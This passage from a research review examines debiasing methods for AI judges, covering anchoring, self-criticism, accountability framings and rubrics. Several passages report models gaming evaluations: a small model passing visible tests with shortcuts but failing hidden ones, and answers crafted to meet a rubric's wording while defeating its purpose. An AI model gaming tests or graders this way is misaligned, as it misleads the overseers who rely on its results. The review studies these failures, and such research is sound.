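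Asking for too many counterarguments can increase bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it is known. Participants listed either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias. Listing ten was difficult and increased the bias, presumably because people took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. The follow-up study *Debiasing the hindsight bias* supports this explanation. Listing 12 alternatives to the result of a football game or the 2000 US presidential election increased the bias, except when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

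### What would the instruction be for a model?

A model judge could write two reasons why its preferred answer might be the worse one before giving its verdict. To copy the fairness comparison more closely, the prompt could ask whether the judge would accept the same argument if it led to the opposite conclusion. Few researchers, if any, have tested either instruction on a model judge. Debates between models produce counterarguments too, but they also add judges.

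The instruction may affect model judges differently from people, for two reasons. A judge that outputs only "A" or "B" writes no arguments, so the instruction would add a step of arguing rather than redirect an existing one. Models also have no known equivalent of the difficulty people feel when they run out of reasons. A model will readily write ten reasons when only two good ones exist, and the other eight may be weak or invented. If weak reasons still influence the verdict, the main risk for a model is over-correction, rather than the backfiring that Sanna and colleagues found.

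### Two anchors instead of one

The nearest experiments on models test anchoring in numerical estimates. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three OpenAI models to predict everyday quantities such as share prices and temperatures. Most prompts gave a relevant fact, such as last week's value, and some added a low or high figure. The models followed the figure most closely when it came from a supposed expert. On the 12 questions with expert figures, Lou and Sun tried chain-of-thought, stating general principles first, telling the model to ignore the expert, and having it reflect on its reasoning, but none of these helped much.

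They then put the low and high figures in the same prompt. The table shows GPT-4's average answers to four of the questions. GPT-4 used chain-of-thought when the prompt had only one figure, and the last column is the midpoint between those two single-figure answers.

| Question | No expert | Lower answer with one expert | Higher answer with one expert | Both experts | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
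| 8 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 75.7 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| 12 | 3,078 | 2,695 | 3,738 | 3,078 | 3,216 |
| 16 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 234,700 | 381,525 | 522,600 | 453,543 | 452,063 |

On eight of the 12 questions, one expert's figure was higher than the answer GPT-4 gave without seeing either figure, and the other's was lower. Showing GPT-4 both figures brought its answer back close to the original. On the other four questions, including 6 and 16, both experts' figures pulled GPT-4's answer in the same direction, and it stayed far from the original.

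One would expect this if GPT-4 simply settled somewhere between the two figures. A person who considers the opposite looks for new facts, whereas the second expert supplies only another number. To use this method on a judge that has seen a prior score, a developer would need a second score about as far from the correct one in the other direction, which requires already knowing the correct score. Removing the prior score is easier. Following the expert, like following a prior score, is also not clearly a mistake.

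Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, came closer to the human technique. They wrote 100 questions with obscure numerical answers, most of them with a language model's help. For 60 questions, they asked the model whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor, then asked for an estimate. For the other 40, they mentioned an unrelated number first, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. The share of questions with clear anchoring ranged from 22% to 61% across 11 models and was lowest for models trained to reason at length.

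The researchers tried several remedies on two small models. In one prompt, they asked the model how it would assess the question without a reference value, and told it to set its own criteria and then rethink. The table compares this prompt with two vaguer ones and gives the percentage of questions that still showed clear anchoring.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, higher-or-lower questions | Llama 3.1 8B, unrelated numbers | Qwen2.5 7B, higher-or-lower questions | Qwen2.5 7B, unrelated numbers |
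|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.3 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Think cautiously | 38.3 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Rethink your answer | 36.7 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Set your own criteria | 19.0 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |

The vague requests failed, much as asking people to be fair does. The specific prompt halved anchoring for Llama on the higher-or-lower questions and reduced it somewhat for Qwen, but it made both models do worse on the questions with unrelated numbers. The prompt may have drawn the models' attention to a number they would otherwise have mostly ignored. The measure for these questions also counts changes in either direction, so a prompt that makes answers less stable can raise it.

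Huang and colleagues suggest that selective memory search may be a partial analogy for anchoring in models. They added noise to parts of the prompt inside Llama 3.1 8B, restored the original signal one piece at a time, and measured how far the output recovered. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the early layers. The researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow and that further reasoning can dilute it. But they traced only ten questions, and a signal that leaves the anchor's position early can still influence the answer through later words. The experiment does not show that the model searches for facts that fit the anchor.

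### A second model as critic

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained a separate model to look for objections to a judge's verdict. This detector reads the verdict and writes an analysis of whether it is biased. If the detector finds a bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. Otherwise the verdict stands. They trained the detector on 1,670 analyses by a larger model, all of which had correctly identified whether the verdict was biased.

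The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the eight judges. The figures are accuracy on items with the biasing cue, except for position, where they show how often the judge chose the right answer in both orders.

| Bias | Ordinary prompt (%) | Warning about the bias (%) | Detector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56.2 | 57.6 | 94.0 |
| Position | 53.4 | 55.8 | 61.4 |
| Bandwagon | 65.6 | 66.4 | 71.0 |
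| Sentiment | 86.1 | 85.6 | 90.0 |

On the length items, telling GPT-4o only whether the detector had flagged its verdict as biased raised accuracy from 71.6% to 76.4%, while giving it the detector's full analysis, with its reasons, raised accuracy to 91.2%. This resembles the finding in humans that specific contrary reasons work better than a general request.

However, the length items were mathematics problems in which the right answer was just a number and the wrong one was a long, faulty solution. A detector that can solve the problem may simply give the judge the answer. Gains on the other biases were much smaller. Yang and colleagues found that the same detector improved average accuracy on two outside benchmarks by only 1 to 2 percentage points, though a larger version improved it by about 5 to 11.

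The detector did less well with newer judges. Yin and colleagues tried it on three, and it lowered performance in five of nine tests of biases it had not been trained on. With the detector, all three judges were also less consistent on position, one of the biases it had been trained on. Gemma 4's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

### Warning a judge or having it criticise itself

Yin and colleagues, who work at the bank Capital One, wanted to know whether a modern judge could do the detector's job itself. Their self-criticism method has three steps:

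1. The judge gives a verdict without an explanation.
2. The same model reviews the verdict step by step and says whether a named bias influenced it.
3. The judge sees its verdict and the review, and decides again.

They compared this with a warning that described the bias before the judge gave its only verdict. The tests covered three judges and seven biases, with 500 items for each bias.

Self-criticism improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was position bias in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, where consistency fell from 80.0% to 78.2%. The warning improved 13 combinations and made seven worse. Many of the changes are too small to mean much. For example, self-criticism raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on confident wording from 99.0% to 99.4%, a difference of two items.

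The warning did better on fabricated citations.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt (%) | Self-criticism (%) | Warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 84.4 | 90.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 65.6 | 74.8 |

The two methods are practically tied for gpt-oss-120b and differ mainly for the other two judges. For Claude, the warning corrected 58% of the original mistakes, while self-criticism corrected only 26%. The warning must also have made three correct verdicts wrong, because Claude's 394 correct verdicts plus 62 corrections would make 456, and its score of 90.6% with the warning corresponds to 453. Self-criticism made no correct verdicts wrong, but it left 78 mistakes uncorrected.

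One case shows how a judge can review a wrong verdict and still keep it. The question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in *The Lancet* had confirmed. The right answer was that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and the wrong answer was that Wakefield had documented one. The judge chose the wrong answer. In its review, it wrote that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but also that the answer it chose addressed the question more directly, so it had probably chosen that answer for relevance rather than authority. It concluded that there was no bias and kept its verdict.

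The reviewer found the decisive objection but set it aside because the prompt asked why the judge had chosen that answer. The prompt also told the reviewer to require clear evidence of bias and to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased. When a judge gives no reasons for its choice, its reasons are nearly always ambiguous, so this rule probably let many wrong verdicts pass review. In the last step, the judge saw its original choice again, along with the review that had cleared it.

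Considering the opposite means having the judge explain why the other answer might be right, which avoids the question of motive. The fraud in Wakefield's paper is an excellent reason of this kind, so such a prompt might have corrected more of the 78 mistakes, but Yin and colleagues did not try one.

Besides warning the judge that fake citations do not make an answer more correct, the researchers told it not to penalise an answer for lacking citations or sounding unsure. The instruction about sounding unsure suited the test unusually well, because the researchers had used a model to make the right answers sound casual or hesitant as well as to add citations to the wrong ones. For example, the right answer about Wakefield ended with "not totally sure though." The judge could have chosen the wrong answer because of the citation, the hesitation or both.

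The ordinary prompt already told the judge to avoid any potential bias and be as objective as possible. This was clearly not enough, since Claude still made 106 mistakes. We can't tell whether the instruction helped at all without testing a version of the prompt that leaves it out.

A general self-review also helped less than a specific one on some biases. With a prompt about "any systematic bias", Claude's accuracy on fabricated citations rose by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 5.6 when the prompt named the bias. On length, the gains were 0.8 and 4.6 points. Yin and colleagues call the general version nearly as effective, which is true for position and sentiment but not for these two biases.

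Self-criticism worked better than the warning when the judge had to check the content. On the length items, which were mathematics problems, it raised Gemma 4's score from 76.4% to 91.6%, while the warning lowered it slightly to 75.4%. Even after a warning that longer answers are not always better, the judge still has to work out which answer is correct, and self-criticism gives it room to do the calculation. Some of the gain may therefore come from checking the work rather than from considering bias. A second pass with instructions only to check the calculation, and no mention of bias, would show how much.

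### Less biased or just suspicious of citations?

Because only the wrong answers had citations in the authority test, a judge could improve either by checking claims more carefully or by distrusting anything with a citation. Suppose it knows the right answer in a share k of the pairs, and in the rest it picks the answer with citations with probability c. Then

accuracy when the wrong answer has the citations = k + (1 − k)(1 − c)

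accuracy when the right answer has the citations = k + (1 − k)c

Yin and colleagues measured only the first. The table gives invented values of k and c that reproduce Claude's scores before and after the warning.

| Situation | k (%) | c (%) | Accuracy, wrong answer cited (%) | Accuracy, right answer cited (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 60.0 | 53.0 | 78.8 | 81.2 | 80.0 |
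| After, if the judge checks claims better | 81.2 | 50.0 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| After, if the judge only distrusts citations | 60.0 | 23.5 | 90.6 | 69.4 | 80.0 |

In the bottom row, the judge is no better at recognising the truth. It gains 11.8 points when the wrong answer has citations and loses 11.8 when the right answer has them. The published results are not enough to distinguish this case from the one in the row above.

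The truth is probably somewhere in between. The warning told Claude to judge the facts, and the questions were about common misconceptions, where a strong model often knows the right answer. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, strict instructions against favouring citations made judges overlook missing support, so excessive distrust is a real possibility.

Four kinds of control item would help to settle the matter:

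- **The right answer has the fabricated citation.** A judge that checks claims should do about as well as before, while one that distrusts citations should do worse.
- **Both answers have citations, or neither does.** Citations no longer distinguish the answers, so any improvement must come from better judgment of the content.
- **The right answer has a genuine, relevant source.** These items show whether the judge still gives credit for real support.
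- **Both answers are equally confident.** If the warning helps much less on these items, part of its original effect came from the instruction about hesitant wording.

The first kind is the most important. The model is crude, but the two accuracies in the formulas add up to 1 + k, so a researcher who measures both can calculate k and then c.

Other researchers have used such controls. Yang and colleagues built one set of items in which the longer answer was always right and another in which the majority was always right. They tested their detector on both sets, along with a version trained to give only a yes-or-no label. The label-only version had done well on the original test but scored zero when longer answers were right, because it had learned to treat the shorter answer as correct. The original detector, which wrote out its reasons, remained accurate. *Judging the Judges* used pairs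 in which one answer had been cut short, so that the longer one was better. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88 to 100% of pairs.

A direct test of considering the opposite would need the same controls. It should make the judge argue against its first choice on every item, including those it got right. This is because the students' estimates of Kohl's chances moved with the arguments they listed, whether or not those arguments opposed the anchor.

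## Does it help to tell the judge it will be held accountable?

Telling a judge it will be held accountable is meant to make it try harder, whereas asking it to consider the opposite changes how it thinks. A person who expects to explain a judgment to someone has a reason to make it carefully. But the research on people is much less encouraging than the frequent calls for more accountability after a scandal would suggest.

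### When accountability helps people

Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It helps mainly when people learn of it before they form a view, do not know what their audience thinks, and must answer for how they reached the judgment, not only for its outcome. In a 2017 GovExec interview, Tetlock called the useful kind "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience" and said that most other kinds do not improve judgment.

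An earlier experiment shows why the audience and the timing matter. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected to defend their opinions in a taped discussion with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they did not know. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half did so afterwards. The researchers rated the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7, giving higher ratings to people who saw several sides of an issue and connected them.

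| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first (higher = more liberal) | Position, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People thought in the most complex terms when they were accountable to an audience whose views they didn't know, but only if they had not yet stated a position. People who had already stated a position thought in simpler terms when they felt accountable, apparently because they were busy defending themselves. People who knew their audience's views shifted their own towards them. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, similarly found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information that key colleagues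 would accept over the most accurate information.

More complex thinking about the death penalty is not necessarily more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list experiments in which accountability made probability estimates more realistic and others in which it made people put more money into failing investments. In one experiment, it made people more easily distracted by cues that are little help in finding the right answer. This is a bad sign for model judges, because a fabricated citation is that kind of cue.

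Tetlock and Mellers also describe what can go wrong when people are held accountable only for outcomes. The food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying in advance for services, which cost the company money. When people are held accountable for their process, the risk is that they put their effort into looking rigorous.

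### Telling a judge what is at stake

The easiest way to imitate accountability is to tell the judge in its prompt that an expert will audit the verdict. No published experiment appears to have tested this on a model judge. The closest is *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which told judges what their verdicts would mean for the model being judged.

Three judges labelled 1,520 answers safe or unsafe, first with an ordinary prompt and then with each of three warnings. One warning said that low-scoring models would be retrained, another that they would be shut down permanently, and another that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The table shows how often the judges flagged subtly harmful answers from two safety benchmarks.

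| Benchmark and judge | Ordinary prompt (%) | Retraining (%) | Shutdown (%) | Deployment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| HarmBench, DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| HarmBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| WildGuard, Qwen2.5 72B | 41.3 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| WildGuard, DeepSeek-R1 32B | 34.9 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 |
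| WildGuard, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.3 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that stakes make judges more lenient. Their results support this on HarmBench, where 30 of 36 comparisons across all types of answer moved towards leniency and only three towards strictness. On WildGuard, 16 moved towards leniency and 13 towards strictness, so the effect may not be general.

The stakes may not be the cause either. The researchers expected the deployment warning to make judges stricter, but it produced the largest drop in the table, from 33.1% to 23.3%. They suggest that judges avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. A simpler explanation is that any extra paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" could shift the verdicts. The experiment didn't include a neutral paragraph of similar length to test this.

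The HarmBench judges also raised fewer false alarms. Under each warning, Qwen flagged 7.3% of the perfectly safe answers instead of 10.0%. Tetlock and Mellers distinguish between getting better at telling cases apart and only changing how much evidence one requires before raising an alarm. Qwen seems to have only required more evidence. Telling a judge it will be audited could also make it require more or less evidence, so a test of such an announcement needs safe answers as well as harmful ones.

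DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 verdicts found no mention of the consequences. Gupta and colleagues conclude that reading a judge's reasoning cannot reveal the bias. But the keywords included "consequence" and "production", which one would expect to appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful content, so a count of zero suggests that the search may have missed some matches.

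Other experiments have tried rewards and threats on models doing ordinary tasks. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, put ten motivational messages before tasks such as coding and summarising, including the promise of a $1,000 reward. Messages meant to motivate the five models raised their self-reported motivation but did not consistently improve their work. Telling the models that the task was meaningless or that effort was futile reliably made their work worse. A judge told that it will be audited might therefore report taking the audit seriously without judging any better.

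Pressure can also encourage shortcuts. *Under Pressure (2026)* tested a very small model (0.8 billion parameters) 20 times under each of eight emotional framings. With a calm prompt, the model passed all the visible tests and all the hidden tests in one run each. Under pressure, it passed all the visible tests in eight runs but all the hidden tests in only five, and it used shortcut language in 11. The numbers are small, but the pattern resembles that of the Heinz managers, who improved the figure that determined their bonus.

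### Does a model care what an auditor thinks?

Accountability affects people partly through their feelings. In the 1989 experiment, accountable people rated their nervousness at 4.30 out of 7, compared with 3.11 for the others. Among those who expected an unknown audience, people who were more socially anxious thought in more complex ways. A model judge that keeps no memory between requests will not meet its auditor or experience the consequences of a bad review.

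Training may still have given the judge a tendency that has some of the same effects as accountability. Developers train chatbots to produce responses that people approve of, which can make the chatbots tend to agree with whoever is asking. Patel and Liang (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, found that positive emotional prompts made models more accurate but also more sycophantic. This tendency to agree resembles the way people conform to an audience whose views they know. When people don't know the audience's views, they become more self-critical, and a tendency to agree would not obviously help a judge do the same.

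Telling the judge what an auditor thinks is therefore likely to push it toward agreement. *Grounded but Not Immune (2026)* tested judges that inspect the step-by-step record of another AI system's work. Telling these judges that a certain problem was present changed their verdicts far more than asking them to check for it. The effect was largest when the prompt attributed the claim to an expert in the field and smallest when it attributed the claim to an earlier model judge. On four of five datasets, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success.

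This need not be conformity, since an expert's opinion is also evidence. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could tell the judge that its auditor expects answer A to win but has read neither answer. That expectation would not be evidence of quality, so a shift towards A would be conformity.

A developer who wants to try a sentence telling the judge it will be audited should put it before the answers and leave out the auditor's views. The developer should also compare it with a neutral sentence of the same length, on items with and without the biasing cue.

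### Do the stated reasons decide the verdict?

Asking a judge for its reasons is another way to hold it accountable. A model writes one token at a time, so its reasons can influence the verdict only if it writes them before the verdict. Even then, the model might have given the same verdict without them.

Having the judge reason before it gives a verdict often helps. In *Judging the Judges*, this was the best single strategy for three of the judges on LLMBar, a benchmark with deliberately misleading answers. But in the Infobip experiment, it made GPT-4.1 follow prior scores more closely.

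If the reasons decide the verdict, one might expect a judge that repeats its verdict to repeat its reasons too. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested this with four judges on performance reviews and career statements that language models had written for fictional employees. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about each text 90 times, writing a justification before each answer. The researcher then grouped equivalent justifications and calculated

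reasoning stability = size of the largest group ÷ number of runs

The judges gave the same yes-or-no answer more than 99% of the time on average, but their justifications varied widely.

| What the judge checked | Reasoning stability (%) |
|---|---|
| The review has at most 200 words | 19.4 |
| The career statement feels action-oriented | 35.2 |
| The review has a constructive tone | 70.9 |
| The headline is a punchy slogan | 83.3 |
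| The review has at least two project examples | 95.9 |
| The review contains a required phrase | 99.2 |

When checking the word limit, a judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next. Shergadwala argues that judges invent such numbers to support an answer they have already settled on. This is plausible, but a judge that can roughly estimate length would produce the same pattern, correctly saying that the text is under 200 words and then giving an unreliable exact count. A career statement may also contain several action verbs, so quoting a different one each time is not a mistake. The results show that a judge's justification is an unreliable record of the evidence even when its verdict never changes, but they do not show what caused the verdict. Shergadwala sensibly recommends leaving word counts to ordinary code.

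A more direct test is to change something irrelevant and see whether the reasons change with it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had judges compare summaries by language models with summaries by older software. The judges saw each pair with no labels, true labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges. To measure the effect on reasons alone, the researchers took the pairs on which swapped labels left the verdict unchanged and compared the two explanations:

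explanation shift = (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

The shift is based on cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. It is 0 for matching explanations and 1 for opposite ones. Tapwal and colleagues report that the judges' decisions and explanations changed substantially to fit the labels. A reader may find a good argument about the text in such an explanation and never learn that a label prompted it.

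Their remedy has the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source. The judge can't edit these notes later and must base its scores and final ranking on them alone. This made the judges' decisions and explanations much less sensitive to labels. It is also somewhat like asking people for their thoughts before they state their position, because the judge has no stated verdict to defend while it collects evidence. However, a label visible during note-taking can still affect which passages the judge quotes.

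### Rewarding correct verdicts in training

Training can attach real consequences to a verdict. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. This requires verdicts that a computer can check, so Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, built 22,000 pairs of answers in which one was better by design. For mathematics problems, the worse answer was a wrong solution, and for everyday requests, it was an answer to a distorted version of the request.

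The judge wrote out its reasoning and chose an answer. To discourage position bias, the researchers showed it every pair of answers in both orders and added a reward only for choosing correctly both times. The table gives the percentage of pairs that judges got right in both orders on two benchmarks. EvalPlanner is an earlier judge that was trained on the same pairs with a different method.

| Starting model and benchmark | Before training (%) | EvalPlanner (%) | J1 (%) |
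|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 |
| Llama 8B, FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| Llama 70B, FollowBenchEval | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

These are large gains over the untrained models, but the scores reflect both accuracy and position bias. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 0%, and one that chose at random would score 25%. A judge could improve by relying less on position or by getting better at mathematics.

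*Writing-Zero (2025)* measured position bias separately in a judge of creative writing. Before reinforcement learning, the judge tended to score the second answer higher. During training, the share of comparisons in which it preferred the first answer moved towards the ideal 50%. This share still varied between training batches, and the variation shrank only when the researchers added a correction for position bias. Even a steady 50% would not prove that position had stopped mattering, because a judge that wrongly favoured the first answer in some pairs and the second in others could also average 50%.

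Training of this kind is closer to practice with feedback than to accountability. Accountability changes how people think because they expect someone to question them, whereas a trained judge keeps its habits when nobody is checking and needs no concern for reputation. But the reward depends only on outcomes, so a judge can earn it by any method that works on the training pairs. A J1 judge might learn to spot answers that stray from the request, which would not help when both answers are on topic. And if none of the pairs contains fabricated citations, the training does nothing to discourage a preference for them. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the biasing features into the worse answers of their training pairs.

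## Does fixing the criteria before reading the answers help?

Accountability leaves a judge free to decide what makes an answer good. If the judge decides this after reading the answers, it can choose the standard that suits the answer it already prefers. Fixing the criteria first prevents this.

### Redefining what a police chief needs

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One applicant was streetwise and the other had more formal education, and the researchers varied which one was the man. Participants favoured the man by deciding that the job required whatever qualifications he had, rather than by exaggerating his strengths. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' genders, the bias disappeared.

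This is a favourable case for the technique, because the bias lay in the choice of criteria. If participants had also rated the man as more streetwise than a woman with the same record, committing to criteria would not have corrected those ratings.

Structured job interviews partly address both problems. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) explain in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* that in an unstructured interview, the interviewer quickly forms an impression of the candidate, asks questions that confirm it, and may give weight to irrelevant features such as height or a deep voice. In a structured interview, the interviewer scores several traits separately, on scales set in advance, before making an overall evaluation. Dozens of studies have found that this makes hiring decisions more accurate.

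Kahneman developed an early version of this method in 1956 for the Israeli Army, where interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' performance poorly. He had the interviewers score six attributes instead, including punctuality and sociability. The simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. An intuitive rating was also useful if the interviewer gave it after the six scores, and combining it with the average worked best.

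The mediating assessments protocol applies the same idea to decisions such as whether to buy a company. The decision makers choose the key attributes in advance, use the evidence to score each one separately, and discuss the overall decision only after scoring them all. A deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud, ends the process at once. There is little direct evidence for the protocol. The main example is a venture capital firm whose members believe it improved several investments, but Kahneman and colleagues say that measuring its effects will take years.

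### Three ways to give a model judge a rubric

A model judge usually gets its criteria as a rubric, a written list it uses to score an answer. The term covers three procedures, and only two of them fix the criteria before the judge reads the answers.

In the first, people write the rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had annotators write two to ten yes-or-no checks for each request in a benchmark of 1,147 answer pairs. The annotators did not see the answers, so they could not tailor the checks to them. They also listed requirements that the user had left unstated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

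In the second, the judge writes its own rubric before it sees any answer. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses this procedure as a baseline. The first call to the model contains only the user's request and returns four to seven questions to check. The second call adds the two answers, and the judge scores them against its questions. While writing the rubric, the model also sketches what a strong answer would cover. This might build the model's own habits into the rubric, so the judge would start with criteria that favour its own answers.

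In the third, the judge writes the rubric with the answers in view. A prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) contains the request and a set of answers, with instructions to write pass-or-fail criteria specific to that request. The criteria must not answer the question directly or repeat any of the answers. Reading real answers can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but a judge that has seen them may already have a favourite, as the people choosing a police chief did.

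Some systems write criteria with the answers in view during training, but not during judging. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed a model a better and a worse answer, told it which was which, and had it write criteria that explained the difference. They discarded any rubric that did not lead the model back to the better answer. The criteria were therefore selected to produce a particular verdict, but that verdict came from outside rather than from the judge's own preference. A second model then learned to write similar rubrics from the request alone, so the criteria are fixed before judging starts. The method still depends on the original verdicts. Other reward models supplied these for the science and medical questions, and their biases could have passed into the rubrics.

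### Does it matter when the judge writes the rubric?

RubricBench is a hard test of whether rubrics help, because its pairs of answers are meant to mislead the judge. In many pairs, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. Earlier judges and reward models chose the better answer in only 40 to 47% of pairs, which is less than chance. Systems that wrote a rubric from the request before judging reached about 58%.

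Human rubrics raised accuracy by a further 27 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues kept the judge and the other settings the same, so the gain comes from the content of the rubrics. Both the human and the model rubrics were based on the request alone, so fixing the criteria early is not enough if the criteria are poor. The models were good at checking explicit instructions but often failed to infer unstated requirements. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because human preferences also determined which answer was better, and human rubrics are likely to share those preferences.

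*RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness with medical questions. Models wrote sensible but generic criteria, and showing them rubrics for similar questions helped. But a rubric that more closely resembled the human one did not always lead to better verdicts, so a developer should test a rubric by the judgments it produces.

One case from OpenRubrics shows how a rubric can help. A user asked for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two judges without a rubric chose an answer that broke the limit, and one of them wrongly stated that both answers complied. The judge with a rubric that listed the limit as a separate rule chose the right answer.

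The average results in OpenRubrics also favour rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 64.9 across the benchmarks when it judged directly, and 71.3 when it used rubrics written by GPT-4.1 mini. On one set of chat questions, however, the rubrics lowered its score from 89.6 to 79.6. Some of the average gain may come from how GPT-4.1 mini interpreted the requests. The small model Qwen3 8B scored 57.7 when it wrote a rubric and then judged, and 70.1 after training. But the training changed both the rubric writer and the judge.

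None of these experiments compares rubrics written before seeing the answers with rubrics the same judge writes after seeing them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) comes fairly close, but it varies the quality of the sample answers the rubric writer sees. *ActReview* (2026) compares rubrics tailored to each case, including the model's typical failures, with one fixed rubric for the whole task. Those rubrics differ in how specific they are, so a difference in results would not isolate the effect of timing.

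A better test would copy the police chief experiment. Each pair would contain a thorough answer and a clear one, and the prompt would label one as the judge's own. The judge would write its rubric either before or after seeing the labelled answers, and the researcher would then repeat the test with the label switched. If the rubrics written after seeing the answers stress thoroughness when the thorough answer has the label and clarity when the clear one does, the judge is fitting its criteria to the answer it favours. Rubrics written before seeing the answers cannot depend on the label. A separate judge should apply both sets of rubrics to unlabelled answers, so that a biased reading of the answers does not hide the difference between the rubrics.

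### What a fixed rubric catches and misses

Many rubrics produce an overall score by adding up the scores on the individual criteria:

overall score = Σ weight of criterion × score on criterion

Suppose a customer asks a shop how to return some headphones. Answer A scores 9 for clarity and 5 for detail, while answer B scores 5 for clarity and 9 for detail. A judge that prefers its own answers and sets the weights after reading both gives 0.6 to whichever quality its own answer scores higher on and 0.4 to the other. The fixed rubric gives 0.4 to clarity and 0.6 to detail regardless of who wrote the answers.

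| Answer labelled as the judge's own | A and B, weights set afterwards | A and B, fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 and 6.6 | 6.6 and 7.4 |
| B | 6.6 and 7.4 | 6.6 and 7.4 |

With the fixed rubric, the label no longer determines the winner. But suppose B also gives the return window as 60 days, when the shop's policy allows only 30 for electronics. The rubric has no criterion for agreement with the policy, so B wins every time. A judge without a rubric might have noticed the mistake and rejected B.

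The false return window comes from *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a study of rubrics by researchers at Amazon. They use it to warn that a judge may miss the mistake even if the rubric asks for answers to be "helpful, factual, and clear". A more useful criterion would be "every statement about returns matches the shop's policy". It could work like a deal-breaker in the mediating assessments protocol, so that detail could not make up for failing it.

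Roy and colleagues also tested how easily an answer can satisfy the wording of a criterion while violating its purpose. One model wrote answers designed to do this, the judge scored them, and another model checked the high-scoring answers without knowing the scores. With the original criteria, 46.4% of the attempts earned a high score they did not deserve. Editing the criteria, for instance by listing things not to reward, reduced this to 36.0%. Agreement between judges hardly changed. Agreement is a poor sign that a rubric works, because several judges can read a vague criterion in the same way and accept the same bad answer.

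Even with a complete rubric and fixed weights, the judge still decides how well an answer meets each criterion. If the judge in the example adds a point to both of A's scores because it wrote A, A's total rises from 6.6 to 7.6 and A beats B. Committing to the weights in advance doesn't prevent this, because the bias is in the scores. The people choosing a police chief had little bias of this kind, so commitment was enough.

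### Self-preference with yes-or-no criteria

Pombal and colleagues tested whether objective criteria remove this remaining bias. The judge only marked whether an answer followed a simple instruction, such as using no commas, or whether a program passed one of 5,685 checks. It could not change the criteria or their weights.

The table shows how many times more often each judge wrongly passed its own failures than those of unrelated models. The last column covers HealthBench, a set of medical conversations whose criteria are more subjective and were written by people.

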